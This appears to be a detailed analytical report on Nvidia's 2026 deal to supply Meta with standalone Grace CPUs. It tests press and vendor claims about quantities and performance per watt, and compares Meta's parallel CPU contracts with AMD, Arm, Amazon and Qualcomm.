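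Eight days later, in NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang summed up the deal as millions of GPUs, "NVIDIA CPUs, and Spectrum-X Ethernet", again giving a quantity only for the GPUs. When an analyst then asked him about selling Vera as a standalone product, Huang talked about the chip's design and its use in preparing data and training AI models, but did not mention Meta. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, reported separate revenue for networking but not for standalone CPUs.

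Huang can no longer supply the missing details on Nvidia's behalf, because he resigned on 12 November 2026, five days before the company was due to report its third-quarter results. Kress became interim chief executive. Nvidia's board said it expected customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption.

### Reports that went further than the release

Several news reports turned these vague statements into firm ones. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) reported that Meta would buy millions of GPUs and "a similar number" of Grace CPUs. Electronic Design's headline also put both in the millions. The mistake probably came from the phrase "NVIDIA CPUs, networking and millions of NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin GPUs" in Nvidia's release, where "millions" applies only to the GPUs.

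Nvidia's later figures make the equal numbers very unlikely. By 31 May 2026, Nvidia had shipped nearly 2.5 million Grace CPUs to all its customers (NVIDIA, 2026). If Meta bought even two million for standalone servers, its purchase would equal about four-fifths of that total. Vera was also about to replace Grace.

Counting the host CPUs does not make the claim true either. An NVL72 rack has one Grace for every two Blackwell GPUs, so a million of those GPUs would come with 500,000 Grace chips, none of them standalone. Rubin GPUs would add no Grace chips, because their host CPU is Vera.

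SiliconANGLE also reported that Meta would be the first company to deploy Grace as a standalone processor, omitting "large-scale", and that it would deploy Vera from 2027. The Decoder wrote that Meta had committed to buying standalone CPUs of both generations. Both outlets reported the possible Vera deployment as decided. Tom's Hardware was more careful and wrote that large Vera-only deployments "could begin" as soon as 2027.

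The largest error concerned money. de Boer (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Deal With Meta*, has a headline about Meta "betting $135 billion on standalone Grace CPUs". Her own article gives $135 billion as the upper limit of Meta's entire capital budget for 2026, which also had to cover GPUs, networks and data-centre construction. If Meta had somehow spent all of it on Grace and received every chip Nvidia had shipped by May, each would have cost:

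$135 billion ÷ 2.5 million = $54,000

That is far more than server CPUs normally cost. The article's subheading gives a lower sum, "tens of billions" for Grace, but this is also wrong because The Register's estimate covered the whole deal, including the GPUs.

### How many standalone Grace chips there could be

Nvidia released two figures later in 2026 that help narrow the possibilities. Its own release put total Grace shipments at nearly 2.5 million, though some reports say "over 2.5 million". In July, Buck gave a rough number for standalone servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'* quotes him without naming a customer.

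"Hundreds of thousands" should mean at least 200,000 and fewer than a million. The table compares the number of chips at three possible server counts with the total of 2.5 million, assuming each server has either one C1 or one Superchip.

| Standalone servers | Chips, at one per server | Share of all Grace | Chips, at two per server | Share of all Grace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 8% | 400,000 | 16% |
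| 500,000 | 500,000 | 20% | 1,000,000 | 40% |
| 900,000 | 900,000 | 36% | 1,800,000 | 72% |

The highest figure, 1.8 million, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of GPU systems. It would leave 700,000 Grace chips for everything else, enough for about 19,400 NVL72 racks, which would draw 2.7 gigawatts at roughly 140 kilowatts each. But Kress said in February that customers already had nearly nine gigawatts of Blackwell infrastructure in place, and that systems with both Grace and Blackwell made up about two-thirds of data-centre revenue that quarter. The nine gigawatts can't be converted directly into racks, because some Blackwell GPUs work with x86 hosts and the figure may include cooling, but 2.7 gigawatts still looks much too low.

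If one million chips were standalone, the remaining 1.5 million would be enough for racks drawing 5.8 gigawatts, which is more believable. The number of standalone chips is therefore probably no more than about a million, and could be as low as 200,000. This estimate is rough because Buck spoke almost two months after Nvidia gave its total, some servers may hold more than one module, and Nvidia did not say whether it counts a Superchip as one CPU or two.

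Meta's share of that number is still unknown. Buck's figure covered all of Nvidia's customers and every standalone server since Grace went on sale. Some of these servers may be quite different from Meta's, because Nvidia also promoted the C1 for small sites outside large data centres. Nvidia could also have found other big customers between February and July. Buck counted servers that Nvidia had shipped, which may not all have been running.

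There is some reason to think Meta's share is large. The known buyers in Bristol and Barcelona account for fewer than 800 servers' worth of Superchips, even with only one in each server, so almost all of the hundreds of thousands must have gone to Meta or to customers Nvidia has not named. If Nvidia was right to call Meta's deployment the first large-scale one, no other customer had anything comparable in February. Buck's description also fits a company like Meta. He said customers were using Grace for back-end data processing, not for web servers or for cloud services that need the cheapest possible cores.

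These clues support a guess that Meta was the largest buyer, but they don't show how many servers it bought. If Meta received half of the lowest plausible total, it would have 100,000 standalone Grace servers. That is more than a hundred times as many as Bristol and Barcelona could have between them, but only a fifth of the half a million servers Meta keeps just to run its web code.

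## Why Meta wanted Grace, and the claim of twice the performance per watt

Meta did not explain in its announcement why it wanted Grace for servers without GPUs. Nvidia's Ian Buck gave the most specific reason, telling The Register that Grace can "deliver 2x the performance per watt on those back end workloads". The Decoder, which quotes the interview, gives databases as an example. Analysts suggested other reasons: a shortage of x86 chips, better access to Nvidia's GPUs, preparation for later Arm chips, and demand for CPUs from AI agents.

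Buck's figure is probably fair for some memory-heavy programs and against some x86 servers, but too high for server work in general.

### What Nvidia claimed

Tom's Hardware wrote that Meta was getting gains of up to two times, and its headline on the interview said the "company sees" them. But in the remarks quoted by The Decoder, Buck described what Grace can do, not what Meta had measured. The figure came from Nvidia, which sells the chip, and Buck did not name the x86 chip, the test programs, or the server parts included in the power figure in either report.

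NVIDIA's product page makes the same claim about Grace in general, promising twice the performance per watt of "today's leading servers". NVIDIA does name a competitor there, AMD's 96-core EPYC 9654, from the Genoa generation. It puts Grace's advantage at 3 times in graph analytics (tracing connections in a network), 2 times in data analytics, 2 times in weather simulation and 1.6 times in microservices. The microservices test measures how fast a processor packs and unpacks the data that programs send each other. Meta's web pages depend on thousands of small services that exchange data, so the microservices figure, the lowest of the four, may be the most relevant to Meta.

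According to the test notes, Nvidia compiled the Grace version of the data analytics and weather tests with its own 2024 compiler and the x86 version with a 2021 compiler from Intel. Because that compiler was older and came from AMD's main rival, it may not have produced the fastest code for AMD's chip.

Nvidia also counted only the power of the processor and memory. Suppose an x86 processor and its memory draw 1,000 watts, and a Grace module does the same work with 500. If the fans, storage and network cards in each server draw another 300 watts, the totals are 1,300 and 800 watts, and Grace's advantage falls from 2 times to 1.6 times. Meta divides performance by the power of the whole server when it tests processors, so it would measure the smaller advantage.

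### Where a gain could come from

Grace's low-power memory saves some energy on almost any program. According to NVIDIA, it supplies 500 GB/s for about 16 watts, roughly a fifth of what ordinary DDR5 memory would need. The DDR5 would therefore draw about 80 watts. A single Grace chip draws up to 250 watts with its memory, so the same chip with DDR5 would draw:

250 − 16 + 80 = 314 watts

That is 26% more power for the same work. The memory is an advantage, but it does not come close to doubling efficiency by itself. Meta's programs use only about 30% of their servers' memory bandwidth on average, so they would probably save less.

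Grace may also gain from being built as one piece of silicon. AMD and Intel assemble their large server chips from several smaller pieces, called chiplets, and data takes longer to move between chiplets than within one. Moore and colleagues timed messages between cores on a 96-core AMD chip from the Turin generation, which followed Genoa. A message took about 27 nanoseconds within a chiplet and between 130 and 244 nanoseconds across chiplets. Grace has no such boundary within a chip. NVIDIA's *Green Light* lists the single die and its fast internal network among the innovations behind Grace's efficiency.

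This helps programs whose cores constantly exchange data, which finish sooner on Grace and use less energy while the cores wait. It helps less when each core handles its own web request, because the cores have less to exchange.

Nvidia illustrates the benefit with PageRank, an algorithm that scores the importance of each point in a network. As Nvidia went from one core to 16, Grace's speed rose steadily and an AMD Turin chip's rose less evenly. But Nvidia filled the cores in numerical order, which would have used only two chiplets on a Turin chip with eight cores per chiplet, like the one Moore and colleagues tested. When they measured memory bandwidth, spreading the work across chiplets made a significant difference on Turin and none on Grace. Nvidia replies that assigning programs to cores by hand takes engineers' time, and that cloud customers with small virtual machines may not have the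 option. That argument is weaker in Meta's case, because Meta controls its own servers.

Operators can also make Grace more efficient by limiting its power. NVIDIA reports that a Grace chip keeps over 90% of its speed when the limit drops from 250 to 200 watts, and about 80% at 150 watts. Relative to the full 250 watts, its performance per watt improves as follows:

- At 200 watts: 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.13 times
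- At 150 watts: 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33 times

Slowing an x86 chip can help in the same way, so a fair comparison would let both chips run at their most efficient speed.

Software can change performance per watt without any change to the hardware. A program that finishes sooner normally uses less energy, and Meta, Arm and Nvidia were all working on libraries for Arm. *Towards High-Performance and Portable Molecular Docking on CPUs through Vectorization* (2025) gives an example from drug research, where a program tests how well candidate molecules fit a protein. Energy use per molecule rose sharply with the GCC compiler, which failed to use the vector units effectively. With better vector code, Arm and x86 chips needed comparable amounts of energy. If Nvidia compared newly tuned Arm code with older x86 code, part of the gain would come from the tuning.

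Finally, the gain may come from replacing an old server. Meta's x86 servers span several generations from 2018 to 2023, and almost any new processor would compare well with the oldest.

### Independent measurements

The clearest evidence on the choice of baseline comes from *Watt Counts*, a set of slides from the University of Glasgow's computing site for particle physics. The group ran the same collection of physics jobs on many servers and read each machine's total power from its built-in sensors. It then divided the benchmark score by the average of the power readings between the 75th and 95th percentiles, which leaves out idle periods and brief spikes. The group also covers the method in *Heterogeneous Computing and Power Efficiency in HEP* (2025).

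The last column shows Grace's score per watt divided by that of each other server.

| Server | Score per watt | Grace compared with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × Intel Xeon E5-2630 v4, 10 cores each | 1.82 | 2.76 times |
| 2 × AMD EPYC 7513 (Milan), 32 cores each | 3.88 | 1.30 times |
| 2 × AMD EPYC 7452 (Rome), 32 cores each | 4.09 | 1.23 times |
| 2 × AMD EPYC 9654 (Genoa), 96 cores each | 4.99 | 1.01 times |
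| Grace Superchip, 144 cores | 5.04 | – |
| 2 × AMD EPYC 9754 (Bergamo), 128 cores each | 5.67 | 0.89 times |
| Ampere Altra Max M128-28, 128 cores | 5.91 | 0.85 times |

A claim of twice the performance per watt could be true for a company replacing the old Intel server, which Grace beat by more than that. Grace was no better than the Genoa server, whose EPYC 9654 is the same chip Nvidia compared it with when claiming gains of 1.6 to 3 times. Ampere's Altra Max, an older Arm chip that sold poorly, did better than both Grace and the EPYC 9654.

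The tests ran physics jobs, not databases, and the Genoa server was at a different laboratory, so its fans and other parts may have differed. Measuring whole-server power also put Grace at a disadvantage. Its server drew 835 watts, but Nvidia rates the Superchip and memory at 500, so at least 335 watts went to the rest of the machine if the module stayed within its rating. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that Grace is generally twice as efficient as AMD's chips of the same period.

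The claim looks much better against Intel's chips of that period. Venieri and colleagues measured a Grace Superchip at about 500 watts and a server with two Intel Sapphire Rapids processors at about 1,000. They combined readings from the processors and the servers' sensors, and modeled the fans and other auxiliary parts so that the totals covered the same components on every machine. Power changed little from one program to another, so dividing each machine's speed by its wattage gives a reasonable estimate of efficiency.

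With every core in use, Grace did about 2.9 times as much work per joule as the Intel machine in HPCG, which depends on irregular memory access. It was about 2.7 times as efficient in OpenFOAM and the astrophysics program PLUTO. In Linpack, where Intel's wide vectors help most, Grace's advantage was only 8%. Venieri and colleagues report Intel slightly ahead in Linpack, at 4.21 billion operations per joule against Grace's 3.98 billion. But those values match the speeds with 64 cores active on each machine, which left more than half of Grace's cores idle.

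The largest gap was in generating text with a language model, where Grace produced 0.159 tokens per joule, more than nine times the Intel server's 0.017. This result deserves little weight, because the Intel server was slower at the task than a much weaker chip. The Intel server's larger memory probably also increased its power use in every test.

Venieri and colleagues also cite Banchelli, Mantovani and Spiga, who found Grace up to 3.25 times as efficient as Sapphire Rapids on selected small loops. Grace's advantage is largest when a program moves a lot of data. Specifications and measured speeds from Laukemann and colleagues suggest the same for AMD. Per watt of rated power, Grace supplied 2.1 times as much memory bandwidth as their Genoa chip, but only 1.2 times as much double-precision arithmetic.

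Intel and AMD had each released newer processors by the time Meta and Nvidia announced their deal. Nvidia says Grace is up to 3 times as efficient as AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755, from the Turin generation, again counting only processor and memory. Moore and colleagues compared Grace with different Turin and Intel chips but did not measure power. XPU.pub says Grace matches AMD's processors in performance and power efficiency only "in some cases".

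Meta's own test is the closest to Buck's claim. A 72-core Arm chip beat Meta's newest x86 server by 92% in data analytics but by 25% overall. If that chip was Grace, Buck's figure was nearly right for data analytics and far too high for Meta's work as a whole. The stronger result in data analytics would also fit his description of the deployment as back-end work.

### What a doubling would save

Suppose 40% of a site's power runs work that could move to Grace, and that Grace does this work with twice the performance per watt. The other 60% does not change, so the same work needs:

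60% + (40% ÷ 2) = 80% of the original power

The site saves 20%, not half. With a gain of 25%, as in Meta's overall result, it would need:

60% + (40% ÷ 1.25) = 92%

At a site whose computers draw 100 megawatts, these savings would be 20 and 8 megawatts. Ignoring cooling, 20 megawatts could power about 140 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, with roughly 10,000 GPUs, and 8 megawatts could power 57 racks, with about 4,100 GPUs.

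Efficiency is a good reason to buy Grace, but it does not explain the timing. Grace had been available since 2023, and by February 2026 Nvidia was about to replace it.

### The shortage of x86 chips

XPU.pub suggests that Grace may have helped Meta deal with delayed orders for other server processors. Intel expected its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 to suffer because it could not produce enough silicon wafers. In *Will NVIDIA’s Meta Deal Ignite a CPU Supercycle?*, written for the research and advisory firm Futurum, Burke (2026) wrote that Intel and AMD were effectively sold out of server processors with many cores. Grace did not depend on Intel's factories, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a 4-nanometre process.

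However, Meta's interest in Arm predated the shortage. Meta began designing an Arm server in 2023 and was already working with Arm to adapt its software in October 2025. Intel's problems could still explain why Meta bought many Grace chips in 2026 when it might otherwise have waited for Vera.

Grace also had supply problems. Burke expected TSMC's advanced packaging lines and its newest 2-nanometre process to stay extremely busy through 2027. But Grace is a 4-nanometre chip and does not need the newest process, which may have made it easier to obtain than a more modern CPU.

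### Access to GPUs

Nvidia's GPUs were scarce, and XPU.pub points out that customers have long bought more of a chip supplier's products in the hope of getting a larger share of the scarce ones. Meta's own AI chips had "suffered some technical challenges and rollout delays", according to the Financial Times, as reported by The Decoder. This left Meta more dependent on Nvidia and gave it reason to worry about its share.

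The suggestion is plausible, but XPU.pub gives no evidence that Nvidia linked the two purchases. Meta was also already one of Nvidia's largest customers and was ordering millions of GPUs, so even a large CPU order would add little to its total purchases.

Meta also had other suppliers. It ran AMD GPUs and had helped design AMD's next rack system, according to The Decoder. Meta's data centres later began running Google's AI accelerators, called TPUs, as Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports. These purchases gave Meta some bargaining power, but they don't rule out the GPU motive, because a company short of AI chips might well buy from Nvidia's rivals while also trying to please Nvidia.

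Nvidia wanted to keep Meta as a customer. In October 2026 it bought $3 billion of new Meta shares while the two companies expanded their work on Meta's Muse AI models (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Bets $3 Billion On Meta*). The investment came eight months after the Grace announcement, so it is weak evidence about Meta's motives in February, but it does suggest that Nvidia also had an interest in the relationship.

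### Preparation for Vera or another Arm chip

Meta may have wanted to get its software running well on Arm before a better Arm chip arrived. According to XPU.pub, Grace could prepare Meta for Vera or let it gain experience before committing to an Arm processor of its own design.

Meta had already tried Vera, and in March 2026 it wrote that CPUs developed with Arm would join its range of chips. Most of the work of porting a program to one Arm server carries over to the next. If engineers fix a memory-ordering bug on Grace, the fix can also help on Vera, although they may have to tune the program again for the new core.

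Meta would learn more from a large fleet than from small tests, which can miss rare faults such as memory-ordering bugs that may appear only under real traffic. The machines would also do useful work in the meantime. Just to compile and test programs, a few hundred standalone servers might have been enough, and Meta already had thousands of Grace chips beside its GPUs.

This motive also poses a risk to Nvidia, because once Meta's programs run on both x86 and Arm, Meta can buy from any maker of either kind of chip. By helping Meta move to Grace, Nvidia also made it easier for Meta to switch to another company's Arm processor later.

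### Demand from AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal in steps. To fix a program, for example, it may read the code, change it, run the tests, look at the errors and try again. The model usually runs on GPUs or similar chips, but the tests run on a CPU inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent's code away from other programs and data. NVIDIA describes running these sandboxes as a job for racks of Vera CPUs installed alongside its GPU systems.

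Agents could need many CPUs. Suppose 10,000 agents each alternate between waiting 30 seconds for the model and running code on one core for 10 seconds. On average, a quarter of them are running code at any moment, so they need 2,500 cores, or about 35 Grace chips. If faster GPUs cut the wait to 10 seconds, half of the agents are running code at any moment, and they need 5,000 cores, or about 70 chips. Faster GPUs therefore increase the demand for CPUs unless the code also runs faster.

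Burke applied this argument to Meta three days after the announcement. He thought Meta's acquisition of Manus, which makes AI agents, would increase Meta's need for standalone CPUs. Manus gives each agent its own virtual machine, where it writes and debugs code, browses the web and retries when something fails. Burke believed this required processors with many cores that could switch quickly between tasks. He also expected the number of CPUs per GPU to keep rising as agents took on longer tasks. Futurum forecast that CPU sales would grow faster than GPU sales by 2028.

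Burke's firm, Futurum, discloses that it does or has done research and advisory work for many technology companies, including those in the article. These commercial ties to the industry whose growth he predicts don't make him wrong. But his argument is better at explaining why Meta might need CPUs than why it would choose Nvidia's. Intel, AMD and others also make processors with many cores. The fast link between Vera and Nvidia's GPUs, which Burke counts as an advantage, matters much less in a server without GPUs.

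Meta launched its own Muse agents in September 2026, so the case for agents does not depend on Manus alone. Yu (2026) writes in *Nvidia moves beyond GPUs as Meta's Muse agent stack pulls it deeper* that such agents have more complex operating requirements than ordinary chatbots. NVIDIA also cited popular demand for agents in October, when it announced further work with Meta on the speed of Muse's models.

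But agents explain Meta's interest in Vera better than they explain its purchase of Grace. Muse came seven months after the Grace announcement, and Nvidia did not present the Grace servers as machines for agents. Buck's example in February was databases, and in July Tom's Hardware said customers had deployed standalone Grace for non-agentic workloads.

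## The other CPUs Meta contracted for between February and April 2026

Within ten weeks of announcing its agreement with Nvidia, Meta announced three more that included CPUs: with AMD on 24 February 2026, Arm on 24 March and Amazon on 24 April. Grace was soon one of several new CPUs at the company. Of the four suppliers, only Amazon gave any idea of how much CPU capacity Meta would get.

### AMD's EPYC processors

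The AMD agreement is mainly about GPUs. AMD agreed to supply up to 6 gigawatts of them over several years, measured by electrical power rather than number of chips (AMD, 2026). The deal could be worth up to $100 billion (Chapman, 2026, *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*). It also covers CPUs, some as hosts for the GPUs and some for Meta's other servers.

The GPUs come in racks that AMD calls Helios. For the first gigawatt, the host CPU is Venice, the sixth generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. Each Helios rack holds 72 GPUs and 18 Venice chips, according to AMD. Schneider Electric, which makes power equipment, has released a 246-kilowatt design for deploying the racks, as Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reports. If each of Meta's racks draws that much and nothing else counts towards the gigawatt:

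1,000,000 kW ÷ 246 kW = 4,065 racks

4,065 racks × 18 = about 73,000 Venice chips

Six gigawatts of the same racks would hold about 440,000 CPUs. The real number could well be lower, because 6 gigawatts is a maximum and may include cooling. Later racks may also have a different mix of chips.

By February, Meta had deployed millions of EPYC processors over several generations, according to AMD. That is far more than its AMD GPU systems are likely to need, so most of them are probably in servers without GPUs. The new agreement also expands AMD's supply of these standalone CPUs to Meta. Meta is to be a lead customer for Venice and for Verano, a later EPYC chip, but AMD did not give a quantity, price or delivery date for the standalone CPUs.

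AMD also gave Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, according to ABI Research. Meta earns this right in stages, as AMD ships GPUs and AMD's share price reaches certain levels. Standalone CPUs do not count towards these stages, so the warrant gives Meta a reason to buy Helios racks, which contain EPYC chips, but not to choose EPYC over Grace for servers without GPUs.

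One advantage of EPYC is that Meta's software already runs on it. Venice is an x86 chip with up to 256 cores, each able to run two threads. TSMC makes it on a 2-nanometre process. AMD designed the 256-core version for agents' sandboxes. According to AMD, in July 2026 Meta was testing Venice in its laboratories, with promising early results, and preparing to deploy it at scale. Fierce Network reported that server makers and cloud companies would start offering it in the fourth quarter.

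The first Helios racks had reached Meta by late October. Meta was still testing them, and AMD expected a broader deployment soon, according to *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026). AMD also said that EPYC processors support the computing behind Meta's Muse agents. A week later, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reported that AMD had recorded a cost of $1.1 billion for the warrants it gave Meta and OpenAI, because deliveries under the two agreements were starting. These reports confirm that the GPU part of the deal was under way, but they give less information about when Venice would reach Meta's ordinary servers.

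### The Arm AGI CPU

The AGI CPU was Arm's first production chip of its own after 35 years of licensing designs to other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm moves beyond IP with AGI CPU silicon*. It is a general-purpose server processor that does the same kinds of work as Grace or EPYC, although "AGI" usually stands for artificial general intelligence.

The chip has up to 136 Neoverse V3 cores, one generation newer than Grace's, and draws 300 watts. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process. SiliconANGLE's *Arm launches 136-core AGI CPU for data centers* (2026) reports that the chip has two dies, and that each core has 2 MB of second-level cache and runs one thread at up to 3.7 GHz. A Grace core has half as much second-level cache and a lower top speed.

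Arm (2026) specifies 6 GB/s of memory bandwidth per core for the AGI CPU, or 816 GB/s for the whole chip. The faster versions of Grace have slightly more per core, about 7 GB/s, but the AGI CPU has nearly twice as many cores. It also has more cores per watt, at 0.45 compared with 0.29 for a single Grace. Part of that lead comes from how the companies count power, because Grace's 250 watts include its memory and the AGI CPU's 300 probably do not.

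Arm's standard air-cooled rack shows how densely Meta could install the chips:

30 servers × 2 chips × 136 cores = 8,160 cores

30 servers × 2 chips × 300 W = 18 kW

The rack can supply 36 kilowatts, so the processors use half of its power and leave the rest for memory, storage, network cards and fans. A liquid-cooled version holds more than 45,000 cores.

Arm estimates that the AGI CPU delivers more than twice the performance per rack of x86 processors. The gain in performance per watt could be smaller. If an x86 rack drew 24 kilowatts and Arm's drew 36, a rack with twice the performance would be only 1.33 times as efficient. Density still matters to a company short of floor space, and Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, cited it as one of the benefits when the chip came out.

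Meta helped develop Arm's AGI CPU and plans to work with Arm on several later generations, whereas Nvidia had designed Grace years before Meta used it without GPUs. Arm also sells the AGI CPU to other companies, and early customers include OpenAI, Cloudflare and SAP, so Meta gets a say in the design without paying for a whole processor programme alone. Meta also planned to publish its circuit-board and rack designs through the Open Compute Project, in which companies share data-centre hardware designs, so that other buyers could use them.

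This makes the AGI CPU a direct competitor to standalone Grace and Vera. All three are Arm processors that any company can buy, and Meta can reuse much of its Arm software work when it moves between them. Even so, Nvidia was among the companies that gave supportive quotes for Arm's announcement. It depends on Arm's instruction set for its own CPUs.

Neither Arm nor Meta said how many chips Meta would buy. Early systems were available in March, and Arm expected broader availability in the second half of 2026. By October, the work had moved on from the processor to complete racks built on open designs, according to Arm (2026). This is progress towards a large deployment, but it does not show how many of the chips Meta was running.

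### Amazon's Graviton

The agreement with Amazon starts with tens of millions of Graviton cores, and Meta can add more later. Amazon says the deal is for the CPU work that AI agents create, and that the 192-core Graviton5 is designed for that work.

Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the contract lasts at least three years. Amazon did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg put it in the billions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS inks multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026).

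Amazon's announcement says Meta will "deploy" Graviton, the verb Nvidia used for Grace, but SiliconANGLE reports more precisely that Meta will purchase access to the cores. Meta can therefore use the chips only in Amazon's cloud.

When Meta buys a server, it has to provide the building, power, network connections and repairs. In return, it chooses the design and can use the machine until it wears out or becomes too inefficient to keep. With Graviton, Amazon provides the servers and all of this, and Meta pays to use them. Some of Amazon's offerings are "bare-metal", meaning the customer controls a whole physical server and can run its own virtual machines on it. Meta could manage these servers much like its own, although Amazon still decides what goes into them.

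Renting CPUs from Amazon also lets Meta keep more of its own electricity supply for GPUs. If each Graviton5 and its share of the server drew 400 watts, 100,000 of them would need 40 megawatts, enough for about 285 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks.

Renting also reduces Meta's risk of owning the wrong machines. If agents need fewer CPUs than Meta expects, Meta can let the contract end, and Amazon has to find another use for the servers. But Meta pays Amazon's profit margin during the contract and has no servers when it ends.

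Distance limits which work Meta can sensibly move to rented CPUs. Loading a Facebook page requires calls to many services in turn, and each call would usually take longer if it went to another company's data centre. But a delay of a few milliseconds would barely affect an agent that spends ten seconds running tests in a sandbox. This may be one reason Meta chose rented CPUs for agents, while Nvidia described Grace as a machine for back-end data processing.

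Meta may also rent some of its Nvidia hardware under the February agreement, so the distinction between buying and renting is not strict.

### How much capacity Meta rented

Amazon counts cores, while Nvidia and AMD usually count chips. Quartz confused the two in the opening sentence of its article, where it wrote that Meta was using tens of millions of Graviton processors. Graviton5 has 192 cores per chip, so that count would be 192 times too high if all the chips were Graviton5. The next paragraph correctly refers to cores.

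"Tens of millions" should mean at least 20 million but fewer than 100 million. The table shows how many Graviton5 chips, or how many Grace chips, it would take to reach three possible core totals.

| Graviton cores | Graviton5 chips, 192 cores each | Grace chips with as many cores, 72 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million | 104,000 | 278,000 |
| 50 million | 260,000 | 694,000 |
| 90 million | 469,000 | 1,250,000 |

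CNBC reported that the deal involves hundreds of thousands of processors, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news digest written by an AI model. If that is right and all the chips are Graviton5, Meta is getting at least 38 million cores. If some are older Graviton chips with fewer cores, the total could be smaller.

Even 20 million cores is a lot for Meta. It uses roughly half a million servers for web pages. If they were all 2023 x86 servers, they would have 88 million logical cores in total, but many are older, so the actual number is lower.

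Meta may well be renting more CPU cores from Amazon than it has bought from Nvidia in GPU-free servers, though this is only a guess because Meta's share of the standalone Grace chips is unknown. Nvidia had probably shipped between 200,000 and about a million of these chips to all its customers by July, and the smallest plausible Graviton deal has as many cores as 278,000 of them.

Cores of different designs also do different amounts of work. AMD claims that a Venice chip with 256 cores has 2.2 times the throughput of Nvidia's 88-core Vera, according to GamesBeat's *AMD answers Nvidia’s Vera Rubin with AMD Helios AI platform*. Venice has 2.9 times as many cores, so each one does:

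2.2 ÷ 2.9 = 0.76 times as much work as a Vera core

Yet AMD also claims that a 96-core version of Venice has 1.2 times Vera's performance per core. Both figures come from a competitor of Nvidia and may rest on different tests, but they illustrate how two chips from the same family can have cores of quite different speeds. A chip with many cores has less power and memory bandwidth for each one.

Comparisons between Graviton and Grace are also uncertain. By core count, 20 million Graviton5 cores equal about 278,000 Grace chips. Graviton4 uses the same core design as Grace, and Amazon says Graviton5 is up to 25% faster than Graviton4. Applying the full 25% would raise the figure to about 347,000. Either number could be wrong for a given program, because Grace has different memory and may run at a different clock speed.

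### Whether the contracts replace Grace or add to it

In its announcement with AMD, Meta (2026) described a "portfolio-based approach" that uses different partners for different kinds of work, which it said would make its infrastructure more resilient and flexible. In April, Janardhan called diversifying Meta's sources of computing "a strategic imperative".

These contracts could be bad news for Nvidia. Burke (2026) points out in *Meta's AWS Pact Reframes the Graviton CPU as an AI Workhorse* that having several suppliers gives Meta more bargaining power and protects it if one of them fails to deliver. Grace would then be a small part of a large mix of CPUs, or a stopgap until Meta had something newer. Meta's plans for later generations support this view. It is working with Arm on successors to the AGI CPU and with AMD on Verano, while Nvidia and Meta described a large standalone deployment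 of Vera only as a possibility.

In June, Qualcomm (2026), best known for phone chips, announced that it would also supply Meta with several generations of data-centre CPUs, beginning with the Dragonfly C1000. Qualcomm plans to start production in the second half of 2028. By then, Grace will be old and Vera will have been on the market for about two years.

But Meta also had reasons to buy from everyone at once. It aimed to roughly double its computing capacity, according to a Reuters report cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*. The goal was 14 gigawatts by 2027, according to The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026). Arm expects agents to raise the CPU capacity that data centres need per gigawatt more than fourfold. If both happened at Meta, its need for CPUs would grow about eightfold:

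2 times the gigawatts × 4 times the CPUs per gigawatt = 8

Arm sells CPUs, so it has an interest in a high forecast. Even if the number of CPUs per gigawatt rose by only 50%, Meta would still need three times as many CPUs. In July, Janardhan said on stage at an AMD event that CPUs had become at least as important as GPUs, and that the code written by agents has to run somewhere.

Suppliers were short of CPUs too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a letter to shareholders, cited by Burke, that two large customers had asked to buy all the Graviton capacity available in 2026. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, warned in February that tight supply could affect the timing of the Meta deliveries. In July she said demand for Venice was the strongest AMD had seen for a new EPYC generation.

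Burke thinks the size of the Graviton order means that Meta's own tests found a clear advantage over other CPUs. That could be true, but a company that cannot get enough processors may also rent merely adequate ones in large numbers.

The dates suggest that the contracts do not all compete for the same purchases.

| CPU | When Meta could use it in quantity | Quantity disclosed for Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
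| Grace, standalone | Early 2026 | None |
| Graviton5, rented | 2026 | Tens of millions of cores of Graviton in general |
| Arm AGI CPU | Second half of 2026 | None |
| EPYC Venice | Late 2026 onwards | None |
| Vera, standalone | Possibly 2027 | None |
| Qualcomm Dragonfly C1000 | Second half of 2028 onwards | None |

In February, Meta could get Grace immediately but would have had to wait months for the AGI CPU or Venice in quantity. A company trying to grow quickly could sensibly buy Grace for the servers it needed right away and still order the others.

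Meta prefers uniform hardware, yet it accepted many types of server, which also suggests that it needed the capacity badly enough to put up with the extra cost. If it had wanted only a better price, it could have asked for competing offers and chosen one or two.

The events of 27 October also fit this explanation, because neither supplier gained at the other's expense. *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that on that day Meta announced wider use of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, and AMD announced its progress with Helios. But companies often install Vera in the same racks as Rubin GPUs, so this news does not show that Meta had ordered Vera for servers without them.

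For 2026, then, the other contracts probably added to Meta's orders from Nvidia rather than replacing them. Nvidia could still lose business in later years, when supply may catch up with demand and Meta may again want fewer types of server. By then Meta will have run its software on Arm chips from at least two other companies, so Nvidia will have to offer a better or cheaper processor to keep the business.

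## Vera's design and what independent tests found in 2026

Nvidia designed Vera's cores, named Olympus, while Grace's cores came from Arm. Olympus still uses the Arm instruction set, so Meta can reuse most of the work it did for Grace.

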